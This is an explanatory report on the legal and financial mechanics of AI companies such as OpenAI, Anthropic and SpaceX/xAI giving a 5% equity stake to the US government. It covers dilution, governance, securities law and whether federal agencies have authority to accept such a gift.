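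An invented company is worth $100 billion and has 1,000 million shares. Founders hold 400 million common shares and employees hold 300 million. Investors hold 300 million preferred shares, each convertible into one common share. The company promises the state exactly 5% of the final share total.

To give the state 5%, the company must issue 52.6 million shares if there is no anti-dilution clause. A weighted-average clause raises that to 53.5 million, because it gives investors additional shares that dilute the state too. If the state receives n million shares, investors' holdings rise from 300 million to 300 × (1,000 + n) / 1,000 million, or 300 + 0.3n million. The company then has 1,000 + 1.3n million shares in total, and n is 5% of that total when it equals 53.5. Investors' preferred stock then converts into 316 million common shares.

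| Holder | Stake before | After gift, no clause | After gift, with clause | Loss without clause | Loss with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40% | 38% | 37.40% | $2.00 billion | $2.60 billion |
| Employees | 30% | 28.5% | 28.05% | $1.50 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Preferred investors | 30% | 28.5% | 29.55% | $1.50 billion | $0.45 billion |
| State | 0% | 5% | 5% | None | None |

The state gains $5 billion with or without the clause, assuming that the company's value does not change. But the clause moves about $1 billion of the cost from the investors to the founders and employees, who own 70% of the company before the gift and would bear 91% of the loss. The clause would benefit even an investor who bought at $1 a share, since a price close to zero is below what any of them paid.

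A harsher clause, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to the price of the new shares. If the state paid a hundredth of a cent per share, a preferred share bought for $100 would convert into a million common shares. The preferred investors would then own almost the whole company, and the shares given to the state would be nearly worthless. A sensible board would insist on a waiver first. Even under the milder clause, employees would have good reason to ask for a waiver before supporting the gift.

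### The stock exchange's 20% rule

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange generally require a stockholder vote before a listed company privately issues discounted shares equal to 20% or more of those already outstanding. Because the percentage is based on the share count before the issue, a 20% issue gives the recipient 16.7% of the enlarged company, and giving away 5% of the enlarged company takes new shares equal to only 5.26% of the old count. Intel issued the government's 9.9% stake without a stockholder vote.

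Public offerings for cash are exempt from the rule, and so are private sales at or above a minimum price tied to the market. A gift could use neither exemption. The exchanges can also excuse a company if waiting for a vote would seriously endanger its finances, but a healthy company making a gift could not plausibly ask for that.

Smaller share issues can still require a shareholder vote, for instance if they would change control of the company. The exchanges also restrict issues that unfairly reduce existing shareholders' voting rights. A listed company could therefore have trouble giving the state 5% of its equity in shares with a hundred votes each, even if its charter allowed it.

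### OpenAI

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would have special voting rights to appoint all of the business's directors and could remove them at any time. The Foundation could therefore replace a board that proposed a gift it opposed. Its rights to appoint and remove directors are separate from its 26% economic stake, so dilution would not in itself weaken its control.

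The Foundation may not be able to amend the charter alone. At the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%, though later fundraising has probably reduced Microsoft's stake. Using the October 2025 percentages, if Microsoft opposed an amendment, the Foundation would need support from just over half of the remaining 47% to reach a majority. This assumes that ordinary shares carry one vote each and that no class has a separate vote.

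Microsoft's published rights are mainly commercial. In the restructuring, it kept access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These terms give Microsoft influence but no formal say over new shares. The companies have not published the stockholder agreements that would show whether Microsoft or other large investors have a veto, a pre-emptive right or price-based anti-dilution protection. Anyone can, however, order a copy of OpenAI's corporate charter from the state of Delaware.

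*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had begun the process for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, but had not decided when to list. The company said it wanted to do some things that were "likely easier as a private company", which may or may not include a gift of shares to the government. Fewer people could sue over a gift made before listing, but it would probably be subject to more contractual rights.

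Promises to two state governments also constrain OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the understanding that the Foundation would keep control and that directors would consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. OpenAI also agreed to give advance notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general obtained related commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that the company would stay in the state. An ordinary 5% federal holding would probably be compatible with these commitments, but a government right to appoint a director would not be, because the Foundation is supposed to hold that power alone.

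### Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO filing in October 2026 made its arrangements much easier to see. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including the charter, the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the agreements governing its trust and founders. Less than three weeks earlier, loops (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was secret. Anthropic still withheld parts of its commercial contracts, including several of the prices at which financing converts into stock, so outsiders cannot fully calculate how many shares it may owe its lenders and partners.

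Anthropic has five classes of common stock, part of a structure its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "novel". Class A is the public's stock and has one vote a share. Class N has the same economic rights but normally no vote, and belongs mainly to business partners. The two largest of these partners are Amazon and Google, with projected stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The other three classes have votes but no economic rights: Class T for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Class F for the founders and Class E for other employees.

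The Trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their job is to help keep it to its public mission. The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German. Before the IPO, a simple majority of the board could issue authorised stock, according to loops. If that is still true, the Trust's four directors could together approve or block a gift of stock.

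The Trust also has a right to notice of certain major actions, which came with the creation of Class T, according to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*. This right does not let the Trust veto those actions, although Bilanz describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The difference may be small in practice, since trustees who hear of a plan in time can remove the directors they elected. An earlier charter also protected the Trust against amendment by requiring the consent of 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

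The founders can decide most stockholder votes. Their company, the Founder LLC, owns the single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new stock cannot dilute it. So if Anthropic needed more authorised shares for the state, the founders could carry the general vote. They could also satisfy Nasdaq's 20% rule if it applied. Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" exempts it from some governance rules, but not from that one. When the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

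This arrangement could survive even a very large transfer. If the state received half of Anthropic's equity in Class A shares, the founders would still cast 50.1% of the general votes, unless the law making the transfer changed the charter. Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the LLC. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust would then run the company, but that the founders and employees can together overrule it until then.

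Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Giving the state 5% through a new issue would take about 950 million shares, worth $79 billion. That is almost as many as the 980 million in the IPO, and far below the 20% threshold.

Anthropic has already done something that looks similar. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published eight days before the filing, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Lichtenberg puts this initial holding at 846.8 million Class N shares. The board may add 2% each time the company's value grows by another 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people.

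This is some evidence that stockholders will accept a 5% commitment to public purposes, but a weak precedent for a gift to the state. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares have not left its control. Existing holders lose nothing until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Delaware law also stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary.

However, the government could get shares from the fund. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when it is transferred to an unaffiliated holder, so the government would gain votes that the fund never had. If Amazon and Google held all the remaining Class N shares, a 5% economic stake would carry about 3.5% of the general votes. Anthropic has not proposed such a transfer.

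### SpaceX, the owner of xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, no longer has outside investors of its own because his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it with SpaceX stock in February 2026. xAI was a Nevada corporation, but SpaceX reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024. SpaceX has since gone public, and its IPO was the largest ever until Anthropic's, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

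A government that wanted a share of xAI would therefore probably have to accept SpaceX stock, which also includes the rocket and satellite businesses. Texas law normally requires the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares to approve a charter amendment, although a company may lower this to a simple majority. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes through shares with extra voting power, so his consent would matter far more than the public investors'. SpaceX could instead give the state shares in the xAI subsidiary. As xAI's sole owner, it could approve the gift alone, but the state would hold a minority stake in a business whose parent could move staff and contracts elsewhere.

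### Gifts by founders and employees

Transferring existing shares avoids most of these problems. Price-based anti-dilution clauses, for example, do not apply because the company issues no new shares. The donor mainly has to check whether any restrictions prevent the transfer.

Section 202 of the Delaware Code allows restrictions on share transfers in the charter, the bylaws or a contract. A restriction may require the company's consent, give the company or other investors the first chance to buy, or forbid transfers to certain people if that is not manifestly unreasonable. It binds a recipient who knows about it or whose share certificate displays it conspicuously. A company cannot impose a new restriction on shares already issued unless their holders agree to it or vote for it.

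A right of first refusal normally lets the company or its investors match the price a buyer has offered for the shares, but a gift has no price to match. Some agreements exempt gifts to relatives or charities, while others require the company's consent to any transfer that is not a sale. A careful donor would get a written waiver. A company that supported the gift could readily waive its own rights, but not those of other investors.

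Employees can often give away less than their paper wealth suggests, because they may hold options, which they usually cannot transfer, or promises of shares they have not yet earned. After a listing, underwriters commonly require insiders to agree not to sell for up to six months, although these agreements often permit gifts if the recipient accepts the same restriction.

Anthropic's founders could supply a 5% public stake from their own shares without diluting anyone, and would keep their 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the pledge covers all those shares, it comes to about 1.34 billion shares, more than 7% of the company and worth $112 billion at the IPO price. But the pledge does not commit the founders to giving anything to a government, and any shares they gave to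 one would not be available for other causes.

The recipients of such gifts do not always control how the shares are voted. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given its chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable authority to vote their shares. A founder could ask a government for the same arrangement, though it might well refuse.

### A gift from the OpenAI Foundation

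If the Foundation gave the state 5% of OpenAI from its own holding, it would bear the full $42.6 billion cost, compared with about $11.1 billion if the company issued new shares. Its directors would have to explain why a charity should bear all of it, particularly since most of them also sit on the board of the business, whose other investors would benefit by avoiding dilution.

Charity law does not forbid gifts to governments. Courts have long accepted that relieving the public of the cost of a bridge or a school, for example, can be a charitable purpose. But the Foundation's directors would have to justify the gift by its own mission, and a fund only for Americans would serve that mission only in part. Unlike the company's directors, they could not make up for this by citing commercial goodwill.

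How the government used the shares could also matter. In *Shenandoah Valley National Bank v. Taylor* (1951), a man had left money in trust to give pupils at a Virginia school cash before Easter and Christmas. Virginia's highest court held that the trust was not charitable because it gave children money regardless of need. The decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and a gift to the Treasury for general public purposes is easier to defend. But if the Foundation's shares went straight into individual Trump Accounts, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation was giving charitable property to millions of private owners, many of them well off. A publicly owned fund that kept the shares and spent its income on public services would be safer for the Foundation's directors.

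## What does securities law require of the company, the state and the public?

A share transfer must comply with federal securities law even if the company's directors and investors consent to it. That law regulates how a company issues stock, what a large owner must report and how that owner may sell. The Securities Act of 1933 governs offers and sales of securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading and the regular reports that public companies file. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both acts. Many of the requirements depend on whether the company's stock already trades on an exchange.

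### Which companies are listed

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised more in November, $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Registration means filing a disclosure document with the SEC before offering or selling securities to the public. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, though staff could sell 10% of their own shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

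OpenAI is still unlisted. It sent the SEC confidential paperwork in June, but in September *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman thought it was a bad time to go public. By December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round. At that valuation a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, compared with $42.6 billion when the press first reported the idea.

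OpenAI could give the state shares with little public disclosure, but the state would have trouble selling them. Anthropic or SpaceX would have to disclose a gift of that size within days, and the state could eventually sell the shares on an exchange.

### When a gift counts as a sale

The Securities Act requires a company to register every offer and sale of its securities unless an exemption applies. A true gift is not a sale, because the Act defines a sale as a disposition "for value". However, the SEC reads "value" to include benefits other than money.

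The best-known examples date from the dot-com boom. In July 1999 the SEC settled four cases against people and companies that had given away "free stock" online (SEC 1999). One promoter offered shares in an aerospace company he had never incorporated. Richard Walker, the SEC's enforcement director, said the companies had "received valuable benefits" even though no cash changed hands. They had gained publicity, website visitors and the beginnings of a public market for their shares.

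In its order *Web Works Marketing.com, Inc. and Trace D. Cornell* (1999), the SEC reasoned that a gift of stock is a sale if its purpose is "to advance the donor's economic objectives" and not simple generosity. The company, which sold long-distance telephone service, gave three shares to anyone who registered on its website, one more for each person they referred, up to ten, and 25 to anyone who signed up for the phone service.

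This reasoning puts a board that wants to give shares to the government in an awkward position, because the business reasons that help protect directors under Delaware law, such as goodwill or less hostile regulation, are also evidence of a sale under the Securities Act.

A company could argue that such a gift is not a sale. The 1999 cases involved companies that were soliciting the public, and they were settled without anyone admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also relied on a 1971 court decision, *SEC v. Harwyn Industries*, and its own 1993 *Capital General* ruling, but both concerned promoters who spread shares among many people to create a public market. A private gift to the Treasury does not create one. Even so, a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on this distinction when an exemption is available.

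If the company gave shares as a bonus with something the government was buying, such as a software licence, the Act would conclusively treat the shares as sold for value. Handing over shares to pay an equity tax would discharge a debt, which also looks like value. Congress could settle that point in the statute imposing the tax.

### The private-placement exemption

A company does not have to register a sale of shares that involves no public offering. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court held that this exemption depends on whether the people receiving the offer can "fend for themselves" without the Securities Act's protection. The US government can hire bankers, question the company's executives and refuse to proceed until it has seen the accounts, so it has little need for a prospectus.

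Most companies rely on a more detailed SEC rule, Rule 506. One version forbids advertising but lets a company sell to any number of "accredited" investors, broadly those with enough money or expertise to protect themselves, and to up to 35 others who understand the risks. Since 2020, accredited investors have included government bodies with more than $5 million of investments. An entity created specifically to acquire the shares on offer generally does not count, so a new fund for OpenAI's stock might not qualify. The fund could still be one of the 35 others if the company gave it the required information, or the Treasury could receive the shares first.

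Web Works could not use these exemptions because it had offered its shares to everyone on the internet. SEC staff took the same view of another company's plan to give stock to visitors who filled in a form on its website, in letters discussed in FindLaw's *Free Stock Offerings On The Internet* (1999). OpenAI's talks with a few officials are a very different kind of offer, but OpenAI should not advertise the shares more widely.

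If the company unlawfully issued the shares without registering them, the consequences would be modest while the state kept them. A buyer of such stock can generally return it and recover the price plus interest. If the state had paid the nominal $5,300 in the earlier example, it would recover very little. The SEC could still seek penalties, and underwriters would want the defect fixed before a public offering.

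### Announcing the gift

A company preparing for an IPO generally may not offer its shares to the public before it publicly files its registration statement, and the SEC can treat enthusiastic publicity as an offer. OpenAI's confidential submission does not lift this restriction. Companies may still publish ordinary factual information about their business and privately gauge interest from large institutional investors.

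In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders while the company was preparing its IPO, and Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus. OpenAI could face a similar problem if its executives promoted a public stake by telling Americans how valuable the shares would become, and the SEC could make it wait before selling stock. A short, factual announcement would carry much less risk. Private talks with officials need not disrupt the IPO, because SEC rules let a company keep a private placement separate from a public offering if it did not find the recipient through advertising.

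Disclosure rules depend on whether the company is listed. If OpenAI used Rule 506, it would file a short notice with the SEC within 15 days, and its eventual IPO document would have to list its unregistered sales over the previous three years. A listed company must normally report an unregistered sale of 1% or more of a class of shares within four business days, including what it received for the shares and which exemption it used. Intel reported its 2025 share issue to the Commerce Department as an unregistered sale.

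A listed company must also tell investors about important risks that come with a government owner. Intel warned in its *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) that the government's stake could hurt its business abroad and might limit its ability to get future grants. Companies going public also commonly agree by contract with their underwriters not to issue more stock for several months after the IPO, with limited exceptions, so Anthropic might need its underwriters' consent to give away shares soon after listing.

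### What a government owner must report

The Securities Act and the Exchange Act both define "person" to include governments, so their rules would ordinarily apply to a state that owned shares. But section 3(c) of the Exchange Act exempts federal executive departments and independent establishments, and their officials acting in the course of duty, from any provision of that Act that doesn't specifically mention them. The Securities Act has no equivalent exemption.

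Under the Exchange Act, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting stock must report its holding. A holding of exactly 5% of the class does not trigger the requirement, but a 5% stake in a whole company can be a larger share of one class. At Anthropic, 5% of the equity held as Class A stock would be around 7% of that class, because Amazon and Google hold so much of the Class N stock. A foreign state fund with that holding would have to report it, but the US Treasury would not.

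Stricter rules apply to directors, officers and owners of more than 10%. They must report their trades and pay the company any profit they make from buying and selling its shares within six months, even if they had no inside information. If a foreign fund that already owned 12% of SpaceX bought another million shares at $100 and sold them five months later at $130, it would owe SpaceX $30 million.

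After General Motors' 2009 rescue, its union health trust filed an ownership statement as a holder of more than 10% of the company (UAW Retiree Medical Benefits Trust, *Initial Statement of Beneficial Ownership of Securities*, 2010). The Treasury owned about 61% at the time but was exempt from filing.

Section 3(c) does not mention American states or foreign governments. State pension funds and the sovereign funds of Norway and Saudi Arabia file ownership reports with the SEC. In 2010 the SEC charged New Jersey with misleading buyers of its bonds. Private investors, however, generally cannot sue a state for damages in federal court, because states have constitutional immunity.

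Merger law usually requires the parties to a large acquisition of voting stock to notify the antitrust agencies and wait, typically for 30 days, before completing it. Transfers to or from federal agencies, American states and their political subdivisions are exempt. A foreign state's investment company would usually have to notify the agencies unless another exemption applies, such as the one for passive holdings of up to 10%.

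| Shareholder | Report above 5% | Reports and six-month profit rule above 10% | Exchange Act ban on insider trading | Merger notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal department | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| American state | Applies | Applies | Applies | Exempt |
| Foreign state's fund | Applies | Applies | Applies | Usually applies |

A national AI fund inside the Treasury would be exempt as part of a federal department. A fund set up as a new corporation with independent trustees might not be exempt, because it might be neither a department nor an "independent establishment". Congress could avoid years of argument by stating the fund's status in the law that creates it.

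### Inside information

A government that regulates a company often learns important facts about it before other investors do. If OpenAI were listed and the Treasury owned shares in it, the Treasury could know that the administration was about to block a new model while the public was still valuing the shares on the revenue expected from that model.

A private shareholder who trades on secret information from the company or a government official could be committing fraud under the Exchange Act. Section 3(c) of the Act appears to let the Treasury make the same trade, but it does not exempt officials trading for their own accounts, because buying shares for personal profit is not acting in the course of duty. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law covers executive-branch employees.

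Such information can easily reach a government owner. In August 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion stock sale that would dilute the government's stake, and Lutnick approved of the sale, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Semafor did not report that the government had traded on the news. Intel's contract barred the government from selling its shares until 27 August, about three weeks after the call, unless Intel agreed otherwise.

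Even if the government has no obligations in these conversations, a listed company may not privately give important information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it unless they agree to keep it confidential. This rule does not normally affect what a company tells a regulator, but it can once the regulator's department owns stock in the company. A written confidentiality agreement would allow the company to comply, but the government could still trade on what it knew.

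The Treasury partly solved this problem when it sold its General Motors shares. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Updated Timing on Exit of GM Investment* reports that it had sold 70.2 million shares under a third written trading plan and would sell the last 31.1 million under a final one. Such a plan sets the timing and amounts of sales in advance, or a formula for them, so that inside information learned later cannot affect them. An AI fund could do the same, but the practice would be voluntary unless Congress required it.

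### Suing the government over a bad prospectus

Investors who buy shares from the state may also have less legal protection. General Motors warned in its *Form S-1* (2010) that sovereign immunity would probably stop buyers from suing the Treasury over a misleading prospectus. Congress has allowed some suits against the government for wrongful acts, but not for fraud or misrepresentation. Intel gave its investors a similar warning about the Commerce Department.

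*GM IPO Buyers Beware*, from the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that buyers would have virtually no recourse against fraud. It quoted J.W. Verret, a law professor at George Mason University, who said he would never buy into a company whose controlling shareholder had immunity like the Treasury's. The criticism of the Treasury's position is fair, but the claim about recourse is overstated, because buyers could still sue General Motors, its directors and its underwriters, who did not share that immunity. Investors later bought more than $20 billion of stock in the offering.

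Canada's government was also selling shares, through a holding company. General Motors considered Canada's immunity under a different law, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which has an exception allowing suits over a foreign government's "commercial activity". The company said it was uncertain whether a court would apply that exception. Selling shares in a carmaker looks commercial, and in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) the Supreme Court held that a government issuing bonds was acting commercially. A buyer would therefore probably have a better chance of suing a foreign state than the United States.

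### How quickly the state could sell

Shares that the state receives in a private placement are restricted securities, which it cannot freely resell until it meets certain legal conditions. Most holders use Rule 144, an SEC rule that sets out when a resale does not need registration. If the company has been filing public reports for at least 90 days, the holder must wait six months. For an unlisted company such as OpenAI, the wait is normally a year. If a founder gave the state existing shares, the state could generally count the time the founder had held them toward the waiting period.

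After that, the main issue is whether the state is an affiliate, meaning that it controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. An ordinary 5% holder with no board seat and no special contract usually is not an affiliate. It can sell without a volume limit once the waiting period ends, but if it has held the shares for between six months and a year, the company must be up to date with its public reports. A government with a veto over the company's strategy would be much more likely to count as an affiliate.

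In any three months, an affiliate may sell the larger of 1% of the class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks. If the company has one class of stock and trading is light, selling a 5% stake takes five quarterly sales. The state could make the first sale six months after receiving the shares and the last about a year later, for a total of roughly 18 months. At Anthropic, where 5% of the equity is around 7% of Class A, the state would need seven or eight quarterly sales, for a total of about two years or slightly longer. Heavy trading could shorten either timeline considerably.

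The state can avoid Rule 144's limits by having the company register the resale. Intel did this nine days after issuing shares to the Commerce Department. The filing covered 673.8 million shares, including 158.7 million in escrow and 240.5 million that the department could receive by exercising warrants. It did not mean that the department intended to sell. Boardroom Alpha reported that Intel moved the same securities to a newer registration statement in January 2026, without issuing any more.

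Intel's contract restricted the government more than the resale rules did. The department could not transfer its securities for a year without Intel's agreement, and after that it could sell only through broad offerings such as auctions or underwritten sales. It could demand no more than two underwritten offerings in any 12-month period. Intel agreed to pay for registration, and the department would pay the underwriters' discounts. An AI company giving away shares could ask for similar terms to protect its share price.

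General Motors is the larger precedent. It and its predecessor had received more than $50 billion in federal assistance, according to *General Motors' Initial Public Offering* (Canis, Webel and Shorter, 2010). The Treasury sold part of its stake in the registered IPO and the rest in stages over the next three years. A sensible seller with a block as large as 5% of Anthropic would probably spread out its sales even after the legal limits expired, to avoid depressing the price.

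### Giving the shares to citizens

Distributing the shares to the public is legally much harder than giving them to the Treasury. OpenAI's stock would still be a security if citizens held it, and the free-stock cases suggest that a mass giveaway would be a sale if the company expected to benefit. The company could not use the ordinary private-placement exemption to offer shares to everyone in the country, so it would need to register them.

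Sending the shares through the government would not reliably avoid the registration requirement. The Securities Act treats anyone who buys shares from a company in order to distribute them to the public as an underwriter, and underwriters cannot use the exemption that ordinary holders use when they sell. If the Treasury took OpenAI's shares under a plan to pass them to citizens, the SEC or a court could treat both steps as one public offering. The case for treating them as one would be weaker if the Treasury had kept the shares for years before deciding to distribute them.

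Section 3(a)(2) of the Securities Act exempts securities that the United States issues or guarantees. Government ownership alone would not exempt OpenAI stock, because OpenAI would still be the issuer. But the exemption could cover units in a public fund that owned the stock. It covers units issued by a separate federal body if that body is an instrumentality of the government acting under authority from Congress. A separate fund created by executive order without that authority could not safely rely on this part of the exemption.

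The units might not be securities. The Supreme Court's usual test for an investment contract, from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), requires an investment of money, and citizens would pay nothing. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Daniel* (1979), the Court held that workers had not bought a security when their employer enrolled them in a compulsory pension plan to which they did not contribute. The argument that the units are not securities is stronger if the fund only pays every resident a yearly dividend, as Alaska's does, than if it gives citizens units they can trade, because tradable units would look much more like ordinary shares.

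Giving shares to citizens could also force an unlisted company into public reporting. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of equity under the Exchange Act if at least 2,000 people, or 500 who are not accredited investors, hold it of record. OpenAI would pass that threshold almost immediately if citizens appeared individually on its share register, and would have to register within 120 days of the end of its financial year. A federal fund that held all the shares would normally count as a single holder.

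Having so many holders would also be expensive. The 5% stake reported in July was worth about $125 per person in the country. If keeping records and sending documents cost $1 per person each year, the total would be about $340 million a year, or 0.8% of the stake's value. This cost would remain even for a listed company, which the reporting threshold would not affect.

A fund that mainly owns securities may also fall under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates mutual funds. The Act exempts the federal government, American states, their instrumentalities and corporations they wholly own. A fund whose units belonged to citizens would not be wholly government-owned, so it would be exempt only if it qualified as an instrumentality. Otherwise, it could face restrictions like those on ordinary mutual funds, which may keep no more than 15% of their assets in investments that are hard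 to sell. A fund under that limit could not consist mainly of unlisted OpenAI stock.

Tax law restricts the administration's idea of using Trump Accounts. Until around a child's eighteenth birthday, the 2025 statute that created the accounts allows them to hold only low-cost funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies. The government could not put OpenAI stock directly into the accounts without a change in the law, but it could sell AI shares and deposit the cash if it had authority to do so.

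### Barriers, delays and paperwork

Securities law would probably not stop OpenAI from giving 5% of its stock to the Treasury. The serious problems arise if the government tries to pass the shares on to the public without registration or help from Congress.

| Step | Main requirement | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives shares to the Treasury | Private-placement exemption | Paperwork |
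| OpenAI promotes the gift before its IPO | Limits on public offers | Possible delay to the IPO |
| Foreign state's fund takes a large stake | Ownership reports and merger notification | Paperwork, and a possible 30-day delay |
| Treasury sells the shares | Rule 144 or a registered offering | Delay, from months to about two years |
| Citizens receive listed shares | Registration | Paperwork, but costly on this scale |
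| Citizens receive unlisted shares | Registration, then public reporting | Barrier until the company is ready to report publicly |
| Separate fund issues tradable units without authority from Congress | Registration of the units and possibly of the fund | Barrier for a fund of mostly unlisted stock |

Congress has removed securities law barriers before. In 1971 it settled Alaska Native land claims partly by creating corporations and giving their shares to Alaska Natives. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities laws exemption*, these corporations are exempt from the Securities Act, the Exchange Act and the Investment Company Act. Those large enough that they would otherwise have to file Exchange Act reports must instead send their shareholders an annual report with substantially the same information.

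The Alaska exemption depends on keeping the shares within a defined group. A corporation loses the exemption if it lifts the restrictions on selling those shares, and generally if it issues other stock to outsiders without another exemption. Congress could write similar terms for an AI fund whose units citizens could own but not sell. If Congress wanted citizens to be able to trade the AI companies' own shares, it would have more reason to apply the ordinary disclosure rules.

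## May the executive branch ask for, accept and hold the shares without a new law?

Congress has not told any agency to collect shares in AI companies, so an administration that wanted OpenAI's 5% now would have to find permission in older statutes. Unlike a private person, a federal agency can accept shares only if Congress has given it the power to do so, even if the company consents. The White House had released no details of its talks with the industry by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), so outsiders have to work out which powers it might use.

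### Accepting a gift

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has long held that an agency needs a statute before it can accept gifts for its own use. The Treasury has one that covers shares. Section 3113 of title 31 of the U.S. Code lets it accept "intangible personal property" from people who want to reduce the national debt, but it must sell the property and use the money to pay down the debt. It must sell on the best terms available, which gives it some freedom over timing, but it could not keep the shares as a long-term investment. A gift worth $42.6 billion would pay off roughly 0.1% of the federal debt, and citizens would receive no dividend.

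The Commerce Department has a more flexible power to accept, hold and administer gifts of property, including shares, to help with its work. The Treasury has a similar general power. Either department could therefore probably keep donated OpenAI stock for years, if owning it helped with the department's work. Paying dividends to every American is not part of the Commerce Department's work, and OpenAI could not make it so by writing that purpose into the terms of the gift. If the Commerce Department sold any of the shares, the money would go into a separate account that may be invested only in US government securities, so the department could not use it to build a diversified portfolio like Alaska's.

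These powers cover only gifts. If an agency obtains shares through a contract, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act normally requires it to deposit any dividends or sale proceeds in the Treasury, and only Congress can then decide how to spend them. The Act covers money, so it would not require the agency to hand over the shares themselves.

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or promise money that Congress has not provided. The government could accept free shares without spending anything, but the contracts that come with them might commit it to future payments. Investors' agreements often require a holder that sells in a public offering to compensate the company for losses caused by false information the holder supplied for the prospectus. An official who made such a promise with no limit on the amount would probably break the Act, and a knowing violation is a crime. Government lawyers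 would have to remove the clause before anyone signed.

### Creating a fund by executive order

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to draw up a plan for a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days and to assess whether the fund would need legislation. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute thinks it would: "No formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order" (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

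DeHaven's position is well supported if the fund is to be a separate corporation. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice the executive branch treats as binding, applied that rule strictly in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). The Biden administration had arranged for Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a semiconductor research centre with up to $7.4 billion of public money. Private trustees had signed Natcast's founding papers, but the Commerce Department had chosen the committee that picked the trustees and had given the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws. The office concluded that the department had established Natcast and so had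 broken the law.

Under the opinion, an agency could not create an AI fund by having private individuals set up a corporation on its behalf, or by treating a general power to accept gifts as specific authorisation. OpenAI and its rivals could set up a fund for the public themselves, without federal direction, but the government would not own it. The president could also issue an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to keep donated shares in one account and call it a fund, but that fund would have no more power than the gift statute gives the department.

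The 1945 Act is less of an obstacle to the stake itself. Under the opinion's interpretation, "acquire" means getting enough stock for functional control. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not provide that control. A 50% stake with board seats could well do so, though a challenger would also have to show that the government meant the company to act as an agency.

### How the government got its Intel shares

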